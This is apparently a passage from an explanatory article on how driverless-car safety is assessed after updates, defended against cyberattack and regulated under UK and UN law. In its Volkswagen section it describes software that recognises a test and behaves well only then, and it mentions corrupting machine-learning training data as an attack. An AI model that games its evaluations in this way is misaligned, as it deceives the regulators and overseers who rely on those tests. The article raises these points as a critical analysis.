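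The 99% is hard to justify on a public road. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, points out that a monitor is less likely to be perfect in more complex surroundings. A simple monitor can enforce a speed limit, but to detect the kind of lane closure that Waymo's cars drove into, it would need much of the perception it is supposed to check. A monitor that is too cautious will keep stopping the car unnecessarily.

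The guards must also fail independently of what they guard. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a majority vote among five independent sensors, each right 90% of the time, would be right 99.1% of the time. But if all five learned from data that lacked some object, they may all miss it.

Updates also complicate guards that rely on a confidence score from the network, because engineers have to reset the threshold for that score whenever the model changes. If there are doubts about a changed model, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest doing more regression testing, which checks that old abilities have survived, and releasing the update to a few vehicles first. They add that refusing an update may be riskier than accepting it if it corrects a critical flaw.

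### How much old evidence survives an update

Strigini considers almost exactly Thomas's case, in which a car with a long safe record receives an upgrade meant to make it safer. He writes that it "seems crazy" to treat the upgraded car as having no experience at all, but this leaves open how much the earlier experience proves.

He and his colleagues address this with conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian methods, engineers must state before the test how probable they consider every possible death rate, which few could justify. In the conservative version, they can state much less, such as that they are 90% sure the car meets a demanding design goal. The method then calculates the least confidence that the evidence can support.

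Let p be the highest acceptable death rate, ε the lower rate that the engineers aimed for, and θ their confidence of having achieved it. In the worst case, the remaining probability lies just above p, because a much deadlier car would probably have killed someone during the test. After n miles without a death, confidence that the car meets p is therefore at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

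With p at one death per 100 million miles, ε a hundred times lower and θ at 90%, this reaches 95% after 75.5 million miles, about a quarter of RAND's distance. If θ is only 10%, it takes 519 million miles, more than RAND's distance. How strict the design goal is matters much less. With a goal only five times safer than p and θ at 90%, the distance is 93 million miles.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, extend the method to a changed system by adding the engineers' confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. Their example for cars is a move to a new city, but the same formula applies to an update. The table assumes 95% confidence that the updated version is no worse, and 90% confidence that each version meets the hundredfold goal.

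| Miles without a death on the old version | Miles without a death needed on the new version |
|---|---|
| None counted | 75.5 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

So the fleet with 100 million miles would save about two-fifths of the retesting. Beyond 460 million miles, more experience with the old version makes the new one harder to approve. This is because a perfect record over billions of miles suggests that the old version was extraordinarily safe, while the engineers' stated beliefs still allow for the update being one of the few that do harm. If they are only 80% sure that the update is no worse, the old miles save no retesting.

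The result therefore depends on two judgements that driving has not yet tested. A company could base its confidence in an update on how often its past updates made things worse, but it could learn this about minor crashes long before it could about deaths. The 90% has to come from design evidence, such as AMLAS or a monitor might provide, and Strigini concedes that claims strong enough to make up for so little testing are "not commonly believable as of now".

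He prefers to ask only how likely the fleet is to get through its next period without a death. Engineers who begin 90% sure that a design is very safe can be about 94% sure that the cars will get through five times as many miles as they have already driven safely. If they do, the longer record justifies a larger fleet, and the calculation is repeated. Companies already expand in much this way, but the method also requires them to state the risk at each step. It assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change, however, so every update raises Thomas's question again.

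Researchers are still working on these assumptions. Bishop has helped to derive limits that hold when the conditions of use differ from those of the test. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Both approaches still require a justified starting belief.

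### Regulating updates

UN Regulation 156, which the European Union has applied to all new cars since July 2024, avoids full recertification by regulating how manufacturers handle updates. An approval authority audits the manufacturer's update process and certifies it for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must check and record whether it affects any approved system. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the authority, which may extend the approval or ask for new tests. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release the update without asking.

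The regulation also deals with Thomas's worry that a faulty update would leave owners stranded. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. But the regulation doesn't set a minimum number of miles or test scenes for a retrained perception network. It relies on the manufacturer to recognise which changes matter, and on the authority to know what evidence to ask for. It doesn't apply in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

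Waymo's American fleet shows why banning updates would not solve the problem. In November 2026 Carscoops reported, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that the company had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet. Until there is a fix, an operator in this position can only restrict its cars or accept the risk of running them. If the fix is new software, the new version will start with no miles driven.

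## How could driverless cars be attacked, and what did Thomas want the law to require?

An attack can reach every car in a fleet through the same network that delivers repairs. In his October lecture, Thomas warned that anyone who broke into a manufacturer's or supplier's systems could infect the whole fleet with ransomware, which locks a computer until its owner pays.

Attackers could also jam or fake the satellite signals, such as GPS, that driverless cars use along with other sensors to work out where they are. Thomas said that jammers were cheap and common. Commercial drivers used them to hide private trips from their employers, and criminals used them to stop anyone tracking stolen goods. Many jammers were so badly made that they also blocked receivers in other vehicles, so a car could lose its position even if nobody had targeted it. Other devices broadcast a false position, which may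 be worse because a car can easily detect that a signal has gone, but a false one may look normal.

Thomas told Gowling WLG that every sensor is a possible way to attack the car, including lidar, which measures distances with laser light. He was also concerned about someone corrupting the maps or the machine learning system's data. The corruption would probably affect every car in the fleet and "could lie undetected for a long time". Gowling WLG thought such an attack would need a lot of planning and money.

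Reused code also made cars more vulnerable. Much of the software in a new car came from earlier models, developed before companies took cyberattack seriously, and some came from free libraries on the internet. Researchers had already taken remote control of ordinary cars, and in 2017 Hyundai had to repair a phone app that could have helped thieves find, unlock and start its customers' cars. Phil Blythe, then chief scientific adviser at the Department for Transport, told Gowling WLG that anyone can hide a car for months to study its codes, which nobody could do with a jumbo jet. He doubted that attackers had much to gain yet, but expected that to change as more cars became automated and connected.

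### One flaw in every car

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but cars running the same software can all make the same mistake at once. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 had an independent 1 in 3,000 chance of crashing on any given day, the fleet would average one crash a day, and a day with ten or more would come about once in 25,000 years. A second fleet of the same size might have cars that never crash separately but share a flaw with a 1 in 3,000 chance each day of crashing all of them together. It would also average one crash a day, but a regulator who watched it for a year would have an 89% chance of seeing no crashes, and would then probably conclude that it was much safer than the first.

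Crash records are even less useful for predicting a deliberate attack. Thomas wrote in his slides that the threat depends on attackers having a motive, the technical capability and a vulnerable target. None of these depends on how many miles the cars have driven, and any of them can change overnight, for instance if somebody discovers a flaw. Attackers also look for inputs that ordinary driving never produces. Waymo's low injury rate was measured on ordinary journeys, so although it is good evidence about the company's driving, it is very little help in predicting what a capable attacker could do.

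An attacker could cause a lot of trouble just by stopping the cars. In November 2026, Waymo withdrew from all American freeways after four of its cars handled road works badly near one city. This was not an attack, but it gives an idea of how much disruption one could cause.

The public might forgive an attack less readily than a crash. Phil Morgan, a psychologist at Cardiff University, says the worst case would be an attack on hundreds of vehicles at once. According to UNSW's *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles*, his team found that most of the people they tested in Britain and Japan would never get into a self-driving car again after a hack. The team used videos and driving simulators, and people may be more forgiving in practice, particularly if they already rely on the cars.

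### Penetration testing and proof

Car companies look for security flaws mainly by penetration testing, which means hiring people to try to break in. Thomas objected that this "can never provide high assurance". Gowling WLG reported that no law set a standard for these tests, that manufacturers chose their own testers, and that a test shows only that one person could not get in on one day.

According to Gowling WLG, a typical programmer makes between 10 and 30 errors in every 1,000 lines, so 100 million lines would contain one to three million errors before testing. If testers found 99% of them, 10,000 to 30,000 would remain, and some of those would be security flaws. Testers would have to find every security flaw, because an attacker needs only one and can look for it throughout the car's life.

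Thomas's alternative was rigorous analysis and proof, which he accepted would restrict the programming languages and methods that companies could use. The advantage is clearest with a common flaw called a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a section of memory than the section can hold. The excess overwrites whatever is stored next to it, which can give an outsider control. A proof can show that no message of any length will cause an overflow, whereas a tester who tries thousands of messages learns only whether any of those does.

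Engineers could use proof in this way for the software that receives messages, the check that an update came from the manufacturer, and the barrier between the entertainment system and the brakes. These parts are small enough to write from scratch, which matters because nobody is likely to prove 100 million lines of inherited code correct.

But a proof holds only as long as its assumptions do. If an attacker steals the manufacturer's digital signing key, a car with a flawless signature check will accept the attacker's update. A flawless navigation program will also calculate a wrong route if it is given a false satellite position. A car can defend against false positions by comparing several independent sources, such as cameras, maps and the turning of its wheels. Gowling WLG's interviewees said that the aviation industry had spent a long time working out how far it could trust GPS to land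 aircraft.

Proof helps least with the learned components, because there is no complete specification to check them against. If someone has tampered with the training data, provably correct code will still run the corrupted model. Thomas's remedy would therefore block many of the ways into a car's systems, but not the corruption of training data, which he had described as a very effective form of attack. To guard against it, a company would have to control who can change the data and keep records of every change.

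### Toyota, Honda and Volkswagen

Thomas thought that regulators were far too lenient about car software compared with aircraft software. He reasoned that an hour in a car should have to be much safer than an hour in the air, because people spend many more hours in cars. This follows only if cars and aircraft should kill similar numbers of people in total, which no country has required. His examples of bad software were more persuasive than this argument.

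Thomas's main example was *Bookout v Toyota*, an American lawsuit over a 2005 Camry that had allegedly accelerated by itself. Michael Barr, an expert witness against Toyota, inspected the code that controlled the throttle. According to Thomas, Barr reported buffer overflows, tasks that could stop running without the system noticing, and more than 80,000 violations of MISRA-C, the motor industry's rules for writing software in C. Many violations of such rules are harmless, and finding faults that could make a car accelerate does not prove that they caused a particular crash. But Thomas's complaint about regulation does not require that proof, only that the faults came to light in a lawsuit, years after the cars had gone on sale.

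He also mentioned that in 2013 Honda recalled 344,000 minivans because a software error could make them brake suddenly. Across the industry, software problems had led to recalls of millions of vehicles.

Volkswagen's case was different, because its software did what the company intended. Volkswagen had admitted writing it to deceive the regulators who tested its cars' exhaust emissions. Formal proof doesn't prevent this, because a dishonest company can prove that its software meets a dishonest specification. A company could cheat any standard test in the same way, including a driving test, if its software could recognise the test and make the car behave well only then. Regulators would need tests that the company cannot predict, or access to the code.

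### Guidelines or law

Most of the experts in Gowling WLG's 2017 report preferred better guidelines to new regulation, which they feared might stifle innovation. They also thought that existing law was strong enough, because British health and safety law already requires companies to identify risks and take reasonably practicable steps against them, and makes it a crime not to. Anna Bonne, of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, said that Britain needed to make money from these vehicles and that too much regulation would prevent it.

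The interviewees' own description of the industry suggests that guidelines may not be enough. They said that the race to be first to market was slowing agreement on standards and could leave programmers with unrealistic deadlines. Under that pressure, a company that takes extra time to follow voluntary guidelines may lose sales to one that does not. Stuart Young, the firm's head of automotive work, said that responsible companies usually welcome good regulation because it reduces the fear of a "race to the bottom". The panel also said that new law might help with updates, data sharing, penetration testing and accident investigation. So the interviewees disagreed with Thomas less than their general preference for guidelines suggests.

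Thomas asked whether manufacturers would guarantee to maintain a car's software for 20 years or more. He also asked whether the MOT, Britain's regular roadworthiness test, should fail any car with a known security flaw or with software that nobody maintained any longer.

In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries within a day, and the National Health Service was among the victims. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014 and had issued a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited only for newer versions of Windows. Thomas inferred from the dates of the digital signatures that Microsoft had developed the XP fix at the same time as the others but held it back until the scale of the attack was clear.

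If cars failed the MOT once their manufacturers stopped maintaining them, they would be kept off the road, but their owners would bear the loss. Peter Edwards, of the engineering firm Arup, made a fairer proposal, that the law should require manufacturers to keep a car safe for an agreed period, perhaps 15 years.

### The Automated Vehicles Act and the UN rules

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it can legally drive itself with nobody monitoring it. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for the car throughout its operational life. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the government can require companies to maintain the cars and keep them secure for as long as they are in service. This is close to what Thomas and Edwards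 wanted, but the government has yet to write the detailed rules.

The Act's safety standard is stricter than the one Thomas suggested. His benchmark was an average human driver, whereas the Act aims for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" drivers, a standard that excludes drunk and distracted ones. But Thomas suggested a confidence level of 99%, and the draft safety principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contain no numerical target. The department explains that early British fleets will be too small to show whether the cars had met such a target, and that crash figures would arrive too late to help the minister decide on authorisation. Thomas had much the same reasons for saying that test driving could not be enough.

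The department instead proposes to judge how the cars behave. Its ten principles include anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding safely to the emergency services. It expects that if each car drives like a careful and competent driver, the cars together will be as safe as such drivers. Driving examiners make a similar inference about people, which is reasonable because someone who sees and judges well during the test will probably do so the next day. The inference is less reliable for software, which may handle every tested situation well and fail in one that a person would find easy.

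None of the ten principles covers cyberattack, which the department leaves to other rules. The most important is UN Regulation 155, which requires manufacturers to reduce known threats when designing their vehicles, watch for new ones and respond to attacks. Assessors examine the company's procedures and interview its staff. Like Regulation 156 on updates, it mainly covers how a company manages risk, so a company can comply without formally proving anything about its code. In December 2025 the department said it had been consulting on making both regulations compulsory for most new types of car, van and truck in Great Britain.

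Regulation 155 covers driverless taxis themselves but not the centres from which operators' staff help them remotely. If staff can drive a taxi from there, an intruder might be able to as well. The department has asked what security it should require before it licenses an operator.

Most of this system is still unfinished. The consultation on the principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The minister, Simon Lightwood (2026), announced in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government plans to put the principles to Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework. A new UN regulation on automated driving, which may take effect earlier that year if countries adopt it, would require every manufacturer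 to present a structured safety case. Nadim Choudhary, of Arup, suggested such a requirement to Gowling WLG in 2017, pointing out that the law already required one before a train could go into operation.

### Drivers who have to take back control

Thomas expected people to blame drivers for accidents in Level 3 and Level 4 cars that were the fault of the software, the design of the controls or a wrong assumption about how alert the driver would be. People stop paying attention when a car drives itself. He said even professional pilots had ignored alarms and flown working aircraft into the sea while discussing what to have for dinner.

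In his slides, Thomas cited simulator tests in which drivers needed up to 20 seconds to regain full competence. Young cited a 2014 study in which drivers needed about 15 seconds to take control and up to 40 to steady the car. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on law reform, began consulting on this in 2018. The Law Commission reported that around half of respondents opposed any relaxation of the laws against distracted driving in Level 3 cars. In 2022 the two commissions recommended moving legal responsibility from the driver to the company behind the system, according to TransportXtra, and the Act does this. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who must be awake, sober and licensed but need not watch the road. Prosecutors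 cannot charge that person with offences arising from how the car drives.

The car may ask the user-in-charge to take over, and must then allow a transition period long enough for them to do so. If they do not respond, it must deal with the situation safely. Once the period ends, the user-in-charge becomes responsible for the driving, including the consequences of not taking over. There are exceptions, for instance if the car hands back control when even a careful and competent driver could not have avoided an offence.

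Thomas's warning now applies mainly to the length of the transition period, which the government has not yet set. An existing UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds, while the draft of the new UN regulation leaves each manufacturer to justify its own figure. If Britain chose ten seconds, a driver who needed 40 seconds to steady the car could be liable for 30 seconds when they were not yet driving well. The Act also does not protect drivers of Level 2 cars, who remain responsible throughout.

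### Accident data and the courts

Proving whether somebody was a user-in-charge when a car crashed will often depend on the car's records. Lightwood (2025), in *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, told Parliament that insurers would need time-stamped data showing whether the system was active. British law already requires insurers to compensate the victims when an automated car causes damage. Insurers can then reclaim the money from the manufacturer if the car was at fault, but Thomas thought the government naive to expect insurers and manufacturers to agree quickly on who was liable.

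In 2017 manufacturers treated accident data as confidential, and Thomas saw a conflict of interest in letting a company control evidence that victims might use against it. He wanted an international standard for what cars record, and he wanted independent investigators to be able to trace each reading to its source and check whether anything had corrupted it. He also asked whether companies should have to deposit their code with a third party so that investigators could examine it.

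The Act creates independent inspectors, modelled on Britain's air, rail and marine accident investigators, to find causes without assigning blame. They can investigate near misses as well as crashes and can compel people to hand over evidence, but nobody has to follow their recommendations. The government is still asking how they would obtain data held abroad. A separate regulator can punish companies, and anyone who misleads it about safety may face prosecution. This partly answers Thomas's point about Volkswagen.

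The regulator will have no access to the inspectors' evidence, because people speak more freely to investigators who cannot punish them. But this means a driver who blames the car may not be able to use that evidence either. The government has not yet decided when courts may admit it.

Such a driver also has to overcome a legal presumption that Thomas called "absurd". Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. If a car's log records that the driver switched the system off two seconds before hitting a cyclist, and the driver denies it, the court will accept the log unless the defence can produce evidence that it is wrong. The manufacturer holds most of what the defence would need.

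The presumption has already done serious harm. According to the Law Gazette, the court in *Bates v the Post Office* found in 2019 that presumptions about the soundness of the Post Office's Horizon computer system had put innocent people in prison. Nine experts warned the government about the presumption the following year.

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to end the presumption in criminal cases that computers are reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Prosecutors would have had to reasonably demonstrate that the hardware and software they relied on were reliable. In a Lords debate in March, also recorded by Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister would change the rules of criminal procedure instead of the law, and he regretted that this would leave the presumption in place. Baroness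 Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how defendants could challenge a computer's evidence without proper access to the system.

She accepted that computers are now so common that abolishing the presumption would cause problems. Prosecutors might have to defend the reliability of every phone record and speed camera. For driverless cars there is a simpler solution, because the government has to authorise them anyway. As part of authorisation, the government could require the manufacturer to show that the car's recorder is reliable, and to give the defence access to the evidence if a driver later disputes what it recorded.
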